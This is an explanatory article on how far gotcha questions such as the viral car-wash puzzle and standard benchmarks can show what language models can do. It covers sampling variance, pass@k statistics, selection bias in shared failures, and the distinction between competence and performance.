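# Gotcha questions and benchmarks for AI models: what each measures and what one failed test shows

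## Gotcha questions, benchmarks and the dispute between them

A gotcha question for an AI language model is a single question, usually easy for people, that someone picks because they know or expect that the model will get it wrong. One such question spread across social media in February 2026. It opens with "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ends with "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question doesn't say so and mentions only a short distance, which for most errands would be a good reason to walk. Many models answered "walk". Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to a Mastodon post. Some later tests, including Jo's, use 100 meters instead of 50.

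The main alternative to the gotcha question is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models by their average result. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system does well on difficult benchmarks but fails at some basic tasks. People disagree about how much a failure like the car wash answer should count against a model that scores well elsewhere, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly how models and tests work.

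### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random choice is called sampling. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output, so an answer that begins by recommending a walk tends to continue with reasons for walking.

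The probabilities come from training. A model learns from text and other material, called training data, which for a leading model amounts to billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. In the first stage, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. Developers then refine the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics and code. Nobody writes a rule about car washes during this process. The dispute is partly about how well a model handles questions unlike anything in its training data.

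A run is one answer to one prompt, and the same model can answer differently on the next run. Sampling is the obvious cause. If a model gives "walk" a probability of 70% at the decisive point and "drive" 30%, about three runs in ten will recommend driving. Developers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the answers of commercial services vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1230 and 23.4 and gets 1250, not 1253.4, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which changes with traffic, affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference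 can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on a coffee bean. Reasoning takes more computing power for each answer, and it can go wrong when the steps are irrelevant or repetitive. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does, so an account of a failure is incomplete unless it gives both the model's name and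 the reasoning setting.

### How researchers build and score a benchmark

The simplest benchmarks resemble school exams. One of them, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including anatomy, world history and law, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, and leading models now score above 90%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so high that it can no longer show which is better.

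One response to saturation is to write harder questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions at the limits of their fields to Humanity's Last Exam, and 2,500 of those questions make up the test. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organizers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. This rule partly explains the low scores when the test was released in early 2025.

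Other benchmarks give models work to do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes Claude, divides such a test into a task with defined success criteria, a number of trials (called runs here) and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. SWE-bench Verified uses real problem reports from open-source software projects as tasks. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a customer service test in which a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves the most money. A program then checks whether the shop's database is in the one correct state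 and whether the model gave the customer the required figures. The model can otherwise phrase its replies as it likes.

Benchmark tasks can be flawed in many ways. Anthropic considers a task sound if two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an answer passes. It also warns that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 runs, the task is usually broken. The same warning applies to gotcha questions, most of which reach the public without being checked this way.

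### One run and several runs

Because answers vary, a score needs a rule for counting runs. The usual rule is pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right on a single run, averaged over runs. With pass@k, a task counts if the model gets it right at least once in k runs, while with pass^k it counts only if the model gets it right in all k.

If a model is right 90% of the time on independent runs, the chance that it fails all four of four runs is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, so its pass@4 is 99.99%. The chance that it succeeds on all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.656, so its pass^4 is about 66%. Pass@k measures what a model can do at its best, which suits a programmer who can test four attempts and keep the one that works. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for jobs such as customer service, measures how far people can rely on the model.

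Testers have to estimate the true success rate. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k runs from those n that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 210 ways to select four runs, and 126 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of selections that contain only failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains that the simpler method of putting the observed success rate into the formula for independent runs underestimates pass@k on average.

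The 66% figure is also correct only if every task is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also has a pass@1 of 90%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. Real results fall between these cases. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If the model had had an independent 61% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A screenshot of one wrong answer cannot show whether the model usually gets that question right or rarely does.

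Part of the same complaint applies to benchmarks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that SWE-bench evaluates a single attempt at each problem, and that WebArena, a test of web browsing, reports only pass@1, so neither can measure reliability. Running each of hundreds of tasks once can still give a fairly steady average, but it cannot show whether the model would solve the same tasks again.

### Four kinds of gotcha question

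People use the word "gotcha" for questions that test rather different things.

The car wash question has an unstated requirement that overrules a conspicuous cue, the short distance, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Model Says Walk*. They find the same structure in ordinary advice, where the nearest pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription or the cheap copy shop may be unable to certify a document. To answer well, a model has to supply the missing fact itself.

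An altered version of a famous riddle requires close reading. In the traditional river puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. If the boat in the new version has room for all three, the answer is a single crossing, and a model that recites the traditional sequence of trips has answered the original puzzle instead of the new one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) credits the statistician Colin Fraser with documenting many failures on slightly changed familiar problems.

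A question can also rest on a false premise. One item in *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a test set on medicine, finance and law, states as common knowledge that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart transplant, then asks who performed the first successful heart transplant. The first was actually a kidney transplant, in 1954. A good answer corrects this mistake, but a model can name the right surgeon without doing so because the question itself has a true answer.

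Finally, some questions are about things the model cannot know. For *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author bought a secondhand biography of a Victorian headmaster, printed in 2,000 copies in 1977 and, as far as he could find, never digitized. He then asked models what they made of the biographer's description of the headmaster's cricketing. The only good response is to admit having no access to the book. He wanted to see whether the models would answer confidently anyway, and did not count ignorance of the book as a fault.

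Some well-known examples fit none of these descriptions, such as asking a model to count the letter r in "strawberry". But the differences matter when someone generalizes from a failure. A model that misses an unstated requirement may be good at rejecting false premises, and training it to say "I don't know" more often would not improve its answer to the car wash question.

### The two positions

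The case for gotcha questions starts from how easy they are. A model that fails a graduate chemistry problem may simply lack some piece of knowledge. Li and colleagues consider the car wash question diagnostic because it requires no specialist knowledge, so a gap in expertise cannot explain a failure. On this view, familiar tests can hide such weaknesses. *PHANTOM RECALL* argues that this can happen through contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which lets a model reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. Another cause is the pressure on developers to raise their scores. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) invokes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and criticizes the World Economic Forum for concluding that models had surpassed humans on various cognitive tasks because they had surpassed them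 on benchmarks designed to test those tasks. A newly written question avoids this problem because developers have had no time to aim at it.

The case against gotcha questions is about sampling. A person can try thirty questions on a model, publish the one it failed and never mention the other twenty-nine. Readers then learn that failures exist, which they already knew, and almost nothing about how common they are. Few people need advice on whether to walk to a car wash, while many need software repaired or an order changed. A benchmark can draw hundreds of tasks from such work, fix the scoring rule in advance and give every model the same tasks, so its average estimates something people care about. A further objection, from online discussion of the car wash question, is that someone who asks in good faith whether to walk or drive implies that both are sensible, so training a model to suspect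 a trick could make it worse for ordinary users. This objection has some force against versions that leave out the purpose of the trip, but less against the original, which begins by saying that the speaker wants to wash the car.

The arguments for benchmarks and for gotcha questions both have weaknesses. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark by any definition, chose its questions because models failed them, much as a gotcha author does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Defenders of gotcha questions, for their part, need to show that a failure on an odd question also occurs in real work. The pharmacy and copy shop cases suggest it might, but only a larger set of cases can show how often.

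The argument mixes two issues that are better kept apart: what a test measures and what a single failure shows. The first is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a model answers "walk" on 100 runs out of 100, there is little doubt about how it handles that wording, but the cause could be a general failure to notice unstated requirements or a narrow habit of recommending walking for short distances. That is a problem of validity, and more runs of the same question will not solve it. Even if everyone agreed on what the car wash question measures, one published "walk" would still be a single run, possibly from a model that gets the question right nine times in ten.

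Benchmarks also raise both issues. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* describes a workshop where experts from universities, industry, nonprofits and government discussed what benchmarks measure. Even a valid benchmark gives an average over its tasks, but someone who wants a model to do one particular job needs to know whether it will fail at that job.

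## What can be inferred from one wrong answer

Suppose a model has recommended walking to the car wash, and someone has verified that the answer came from the named model, at the stated reasoning setting, with nothing earlier in the conversation to steer it. This one answer disproves the claim that the model never makes such a mistake. It is only weak evidence against the claim that the model usually gets such questions right. It also doesn't show that the model cannot answer the question, since the next run may be correct.

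A single wrong answer supports only the claim that a model sometimes fails, but people arguing about AI often use one to claim an inability, as in "It can't even work out that you need the car". A defender who replies with a correct answer from the same model has shown that it can get the question right, but not that it usually does.

Some jobs require a model that never, or almost never, makes a mistake. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues addressed surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. They wrote that bile ducts should not be cut and planes should not crash, but both happen. A high average is little comfort when one error can do that much damage. Suppose a model saves a firm $10 for each case it handles correctly and costs it $100,000 for each one it gets wrong. The firm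 breaks even at about one error in 10,000 cases. If the true error rate were that low, a test of 100 randomly chosen cases would turn up an error only about 1% of the time. One error in such a test is therefore a good reason not to use the model for that job, even though it scored 99%.

### How the failure reached the reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far one failure should change an opinion. Suppose a reader thinks that a model is either weak and fails a certain kind of question 80% of the time, or reliable and fails 1% of the time. The reader gives a 10% probability to the model being weak and 90% to it being reliable. The reader then asks the model one randomly chosen question of this kind and gets a wrong answer.

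The chance that the model is weak and fails is 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.080. The chance that it is reliable and fails is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.009. The total chance of a failure is therefore 0.089. After one wrong answer, the probability that the model is weak is 0.080 / 0.089, or about 90%, up from 10% before the test. A single example can therefore be strong evidence. The increase is this large because a weak model is 80 times as likely as a reliable one to fail.

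Now suppose the reader ran no test but saw the failure online, because 500 people had each tried a question of this kind and at least one had posted a wrong answer. What matters then is the chance of at least one failure in 500 attempts. For a weak model, failure is practically certain. For a reliable model, the chance that all 500 answers are correct is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.993. The calculation becomes 0.10 × 1 = 0.100 for the weak model and 0.90 × 0.993 = 0.894 for the reliable one. The probability that the model is weak is therefore 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.894), or about 10%, the same as before the reader saw the failure.

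The wrong answer may be the same, word for word, in both cases. In the second, though, the reader would almost certainly have seen a failure whichever type of model it was, so seeing one carries almost no information. Intermediate numbers of attempts give intermediate results:

| Independent attempts behind one published failure | Chance that a reliable model fails at least once | Probability that the model is weak |
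|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 5 | 5% | 69% |
| 30 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

Readers seldom know how many attempts a screenshot was chosen from. For a model with millions of users the number is probably large, and users have an incentive to post the funniest result. During the early arguments about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people like to share good samples but critics like to share bad ones even more. Selecting good samples also distorts opinion, since an impressive poem may be the best of fifty.

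Publishing the number of failures along with the number of attempts would remove most of the problem, because in 500 attempts a weak model should fail about 400 times and a reliable one about 5 times. Readers can also write a new question of the same kind, commit to it before seeing the answer, and treat the result much like the random draw in the first calculation. The exact percentages depend on the assumption that only two types of model exist, when real models can fall anywhere between them, but the effect of selection would remain without it.

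### Rates from one trial, and from a clean record

The Bayesian example began with definite opinions about the model. A tester who has none can instead calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For one failure in one trial, the standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives an interval for the failure rate of 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because the method rejects any rate that gives the observed failure a chance of less than 2.5%, and the chance of a failure in a single trial is the failure rate itself. One failure is therefore compatible with a model that gets 97 questions in 100 right and with one that gets none right.

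The formula that evaluators use most often does worse here. It takes the observed rate p and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of trials. After one failure in one trial, p is 1, the square root is zero, and the result is a failure rate of 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests, that the formula gives no uncertainty whenever a model gets everything right or everything wrong. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that begins by treating all rates as equally likely, and they consider the exact method too cautious. With so little data, the result depends largely on the choice of method. For one failure in one trial, the Wilson method gives about 21% to 100% and the Bayesian method about 16% to 99%.

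After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Eypasch and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. Thirty correct answers in a row put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%. The firm that can tolerate one error in 10,000 cases would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For very short records it is better to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly. Someone who answers a critic's screenshot with ten correct runs in a row has ruled out only failure rates above 26%, at the same 95% confidence.

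The 3/n rule ignores whatever else the tester knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events nobody has yet observed, warns that calculations that assume no prior knowledge can conflict with each other, and that a deliberately cautious upper limit may backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. It recommends using all the available information and being open about it. For example, a tester who has seen the model miss several similar questions should not treat 30 runs without an error on a new question as if they came from an unknown system.

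### Repeated runs and different questions

These intervals describe a failure rate, but what the rate applies to depends on how the test was run. Running one question many times measures how often the model fails that question, while running many questions of one kind once each measures how often it fails questions of that kind.

Ten failures in ten runs of the original car wash question give an exact interval of about 69% to 100% for the failure rate, but only for that wording. How much they show about other questions with an unstated requirement depends on how a model's failures are spread across questions. The reliable model's 1% failure rate might mean that every question has a 1% chance of failing on each run. Ten failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.01 to the tenth power, and the reader could rule out the reliable model. But the rate might also mean that the model gets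 99 questions in 100 right every time and one wrong every time. If the reader has picked that one question, all ten runs will fail. If the weak model is also consistent, always failing the same 80 questions in 100, the nine extra runs leave the reader's estimate at 90%, where the first run put it.

Rerunning a famous question can show that the published answer was not a fluke of sampling. But people shared the question because models failed it, so even repeated failures don't show that the question is typical.

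New questions may also resemble earlier ones more than they appear to. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each. A small mathematics model attempted each variant 64 times. The choice of template accounted for about three quarters of the variation in success, so the model tended to do well or badly on all variants of a template. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants from each of ten templates.

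Survey statisticians use a formula to estimate this loss. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same source, m questions from that source give about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten variants of one template give as much information as 10 / 7.66, or about 1.3, unrelated problems. Even a thousand variants would be equivalent to fewer than 1.4. Changing the distance in the car wash question to 60 meters, then 70, then 80, may add equally little information.

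On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the software project a task came from typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation. By the same formula, ten tasks from one project give as much information as between seven and eight independent tasks. Even when several questions are called "the same kind", testers have to measure how much one of them reveals about the others.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on five benchmarks, with five prompt variants for each. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to wording. The correlation between a model's size and the spread of its results across prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks. The models tested were small, so the result may not apply to the leading ones, but it is a reason not to assume that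 a bigger model will give the same answer when a question is reworded.

Sampling noise can also be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 responses about alternative uses for plastic bottles and found that differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model accounted for about 11% to 34% of the total variance. Some models were consistent enough to rank roughly from a few responses, but Grok 4.1 varied so much that one response could make a top model look average. The task has no single right answer, and the proportions may differ for mathematics or code.

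Running a model once on each of ten similar questions usually shows more about how it handles that kind of question than running it ten times on one of them. Repeating one question is better when that exact request will come up repeatedly, as it might in an automated system that sends a model the same instructions every day.

### Competence and performance

Even a rate measured on many well-chosen questions describes only what a model does under the conditions of the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

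Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines should also distinguish performance from competence, and used research with infants to show how. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but poor control of their hands could produce the same behavior. Psychologists therefore devised a test that needs no hand control, in which infants watched puppet shows of an object either resting on a surface or floating in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

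Machines can also be constrained in how they answer. Firestone described image-recognition networks that labeled an abstract pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "a meaningless pattern", which makes the mistake less bizarre than it looks. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same patterns and a similarly short list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

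Removing a constraint can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never its grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability. In Firestone's machine example, nine image networks had to say whether two shapes were the same. They could learn whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on "same or different". Networks and people had the same two options, and because people did better, eyesight and other human limits could not explain the gap. Firestone concluded that the networks had a real deficit. The networks of 2020 are very different from current language models, but researchers can still list the explanations for a failure other than a missing ability, remove them one by one, and see whether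 the failure remains.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied how auxiliary task demands affect language models' test results. An auxiliary task demand is a difficulty in a test that has nothing to do with the ability being tested. For example, to find out whether a model distinguishes "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs", a researcher can ask it which sentence is more grammatical and have it reply with 1 or 2. The model then also has to interpret the question and link each sentence to a number. The researcher can avoid these demands by checking which sentence the model considers more probable. Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding methods in four areas, using 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models generally did better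 with the less demanding methods, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relation was statistically significant in three of the four areas.

The exception was a set of reasoning puzzles that closely resemble gotcha questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The larger models were much more likely to give the tempting answer, even when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two prices. The smaller models gave the correct price a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much more probability to other answers. An easier format can reveal an ability, but it can also hide a weakness. A choice between only those two prices would have credited the smaller models with an answer they were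 unlikely to produce.

All of these were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and current models are far more capable. More recent versions of the argument also include how much a model computes before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, since updated to cover reasoning models, discuss limits on this computation as well as task demands. They use the name "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. In one example, an experimental model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and then needs larger jars. Given the same question, the same model favored "jars" with few internal steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, with more. A failure at a low reasoning setting is therefore weak evidence about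 what the model does at a high one.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe interference, in which a network has learned a general method but something else in the network disrupts it. For example, small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can contain a correct general method and still get new problems wrong because memorized answers compete with it. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that both successes and failures are "defeasible evidence", which further facts can overturn.

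Whether a demand counts as auxiliary depends on the ability under discussion, and disagreements about gotcha questions are often about which ability that is. If the claim is that a model doesn't know a car must be at the car wash, the conspicuous short distance is a distraction, and a tester should ask directly whether the car has to be there. But if the claim is that the model fails to use this knowledge without a reminder, the distraction is the point of the test, and removing it would make the question easier but no fairer. A wrong answer of "walk" is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge and much better evidence that it failed to apply it. People who ask a model for everyday advice depend on it to apply what it knows.

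### Showing that an ability is present or absent

In July 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer experimenting with GPT-3, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had "failed" him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and he attributed the failures to himself.

"The model can do this" means that some prompt, with some settings, gets the right result, so one genuine success proves it. To refute it, a tester would have to try every possible prompt, which nobody can do. Even many identical failures may not help refute it, and a commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described how this had happened with published errors. At temperature zero, a prompt on which the most probable tokens lead to a wrong answer will fail every time. With random sampling and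 a step that ranks several candidate answers, the same model might get the question right almost every time.

A success needs checking too. The car wash question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right half the time and has a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten runs. Someone who tries dozens of prompts until one works is selecting results, just like a critic who tries dozens of questions until the model gets one wrong. The new prompt may also give the answer away, for instance by telling the model to think about where the car needs to be. A success is good evidence of an ability when the answer is hard to guess, the prompt doesn't contain it, and the same prompt also works on new questions.

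A more practical objection is that an ability that appears only under expert prompting does little for ordinary users. Most people ask once, in their own words, and have no reason to doubt the answer. Someone who knew which hint to give often wouldn't need to ask.

A prompt that repairs one failure can also cause others. After critics showed GPT-3 giving serious answers to nonsense questions, a user wrote a prompt that allowed it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, added the option "I don't know" and some examples, then published every question he ran with this prompt so that nobody could accuse him of choosing the worst results. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it replied "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he reran some of the questions with the user's original prompt, GPT-3 still rejected the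 meaningful questions it had rejected before, and it gave wrong answers to the ones it had answered with "I don't know". The new prompt had made GPT-3 better at handling nonsense but worse at handling some questions that made sense, which testing only the original failures would not have shown.

Which claim matters depends on who will use the model. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack has to allow for attackers who will spend weeks on their prompts, so one success under elaborate prompting is important, and repeated failures under plain prompting are not reassuring. For a chatbot that advises the public, the relevant figure is the success rate with the wording and settings the public uses.

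A post about story writing with *GPT-3* asserts that a failed task proves only that the prompt didn't work, not that the model can't do the task. Taken literally, this would mean that no failure could ever show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. The defense was more reasonable in 2020, when GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and a plain question might not look like a request for a correct answer. Developers now train models to answer plain questions, so a failure on a clearly worded one is harder to blame on the prompt.

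A defender who blames a failure on the prompt or settings can make that claim testable by specifying the prompt, reasoning setting, number of runs and expected success rate in advance, then trying them on questions neither side has used before. If the model does well, prompting or settings probably caused the original failure. If it keeps failing after a fair number of such attempts, that doesn't prove it cannot do the task. But the claim that it does not do the task under any conditions anyone has managed to specify is then well supported, which is enough for most decisions about using the model.

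## The argument that gotcha questions go beyond the training data

Some people give a single failure more weight than the statistics alone would justify, because they think an unfamiliar question tests something that a familiar one cannot. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can answer a familiar question from patterns it stored during training, without working anything out.
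2. Benchmark questions resemble text in the training data, so a model can score well on them from stored patterns.
3. Stored patterns are no help with a question that has no close match in the training data.
4. Such a question therefore separates stored patterns from reasoning. A model that can reason will get it right, and a model that has only patterns will get it wrong.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay used a short version of this argument to explain the car wash answers. He asked whether models had "seen this kind of question before" and said that if not, they can make such mistakes. Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, drew a much broader conclusion from a sliding-tile puzzle and other simple tasks that leading models of the time had failed. He was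 certain that training on these tasks would fix the failures, but he doubted that this kind of system could handle any novel reasoning if everything else the models had learned didn't carry over to tasks this simple.

Some versions of the argument are impossible to refute. Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why* describes how an early ChatGPT solved a riddle about which of three switches controls a light bulb upstairs. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took its logical successes as proof that the training data contained a lot of such logic. If every right answer is attributed to memorization and every wrong one to a failure to reason, no result can be evidence that a model reasons. A fair test requires the tester to rule out memorization before asking the questions.

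### Crocodiles and Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to design such questions long before current chatbots. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, a 2013 lecture at a major AI conference, he asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has read about this, but people can work out that a crocodile's legs are too short for it to jump the hedges.

A program can also answer "no" by what Levesque called a cheap trick. It searches for any mention of crocodiles in steeplechases, finds none, and treats whatever it can't find as nonexistent. The answer is right, but the program has used no knowledge of crocodiles or hedges. Levesque pointed out that the same trick would give the wrong answer about gazelles, which can jump but don't appear in reports of steeplechases either. He was concerned that a program could pass without deserving to, which is the opposite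 of a gotcha author's concern.

His remedy was the Winograd schema, which takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, but the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of steel", the word "it" means the ball. Replacing "steel" with "styrofoam" makes "it" mean the table. A schema is therefore a minimal pair, meaning two versions of a question that differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. Because nearly all the words are the same, a program that only counts which words tend to occur together should do little better than chance.

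Levesque also suggested replacing the material's name with an invented one, XYZZY, and supplying some facts about the material, including that it is 98% air. A reader who understands that fact can tell that the table was the thing made of XYZZY. Because the name is invented, the answer could not have appeared in any earlier text.

According to the bibliography in *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, Levesque first proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 and expanded it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis (2015) wrote that the best outcome he could imagine was for researchers to see past the "false promise and limitations of corpus-based learning" (learning from large collections of text) and return to the foundations of commonsense reasoning. The software company Nuance sponsored a contest in 2016 with a $25,000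 prize, which nobody won. The prize is no longer on offer, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge.

But by 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text, with some extra training on similar problems, were getting more than 90% of the schemas right. Either text contains more common sense than the designers expected, or the models relied on subtler tricks than the designers had guarded against. Either way, experts who had thought hard about the limits of learning from text had misjudged them. People who write gotcha questions usually do far less to rule out a stored answer than these experts did.

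### Reporting bias

There is still good reason to expect that people rarely write down common-sense facts. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term reporting bias for the difference between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Writers said that someone "was late" about 15 times as often as they said that someone "was on time", and phrases such as "my eyes" were nearly 400 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen". Texts also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

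Gordon and Van Durme explained much of this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't usually write "I paid for the book and then I owned it." Some facts are so basic that people hardly ever state them. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the fact that a physical object can't be in different places at the same time.

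The car wash question depends on almost exactly this fact, that a car still at home is not at the car wash. People who write about getting a car washed don't explain that they brought it along, but plenty of advice on health, money and the environment recommends walking short distances. If a program learned only by counting explicit statements, its training text would contain the case for walking far more often than the reason to drive.

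But obvious facts also get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Someone who complains about the line of cars at the car wash implies that people drive there. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that software could search for sentences like these. A language model learns from every word of its training text, so it picks up some of this information without a special search. Reporting bias is therefore a reason to suspect a gap in what a model has learned, but a tester has to check whether the gap exists.

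### Three meanings of "absent"

When people say that a question is absent from the training data, they may mean that a fact is missing, that a combination of facts is missing, or that similar text is so common that it biases the model toward a wrong answer. A failure means something different in each case.

A model cannot deduce what the biographer in *Doctor Fry's test* wrote about the headmaster's cricketing if that fact is missing from its training data. An invented answer shows that the model doesn't recognize or admit the limits of its knowledge, but it doesn't show how well the model reasons from facts it has.

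A combination is missing when the training data contain all the facts but no text that puts them together, as may once have been true of crocodiles and steeplechases. A failure of this kind comes closest to supporting the argument, because the model knew the facts but didn't combine them. To be sure that it knew them, a tester has to ask about each fact separately, since a model might fail simply because it doesn't know what a steeplechase is.

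An altered river puzzle poses a different problem, because the training data contain too much that resembles it. A model that recites the traditional solution has followed a familiar pattern over the details of the question. The same model might solve an equally hard puzzle that doesn't resemble a well-known one, so the tester needs to test it on one before concluding that it can't reason.

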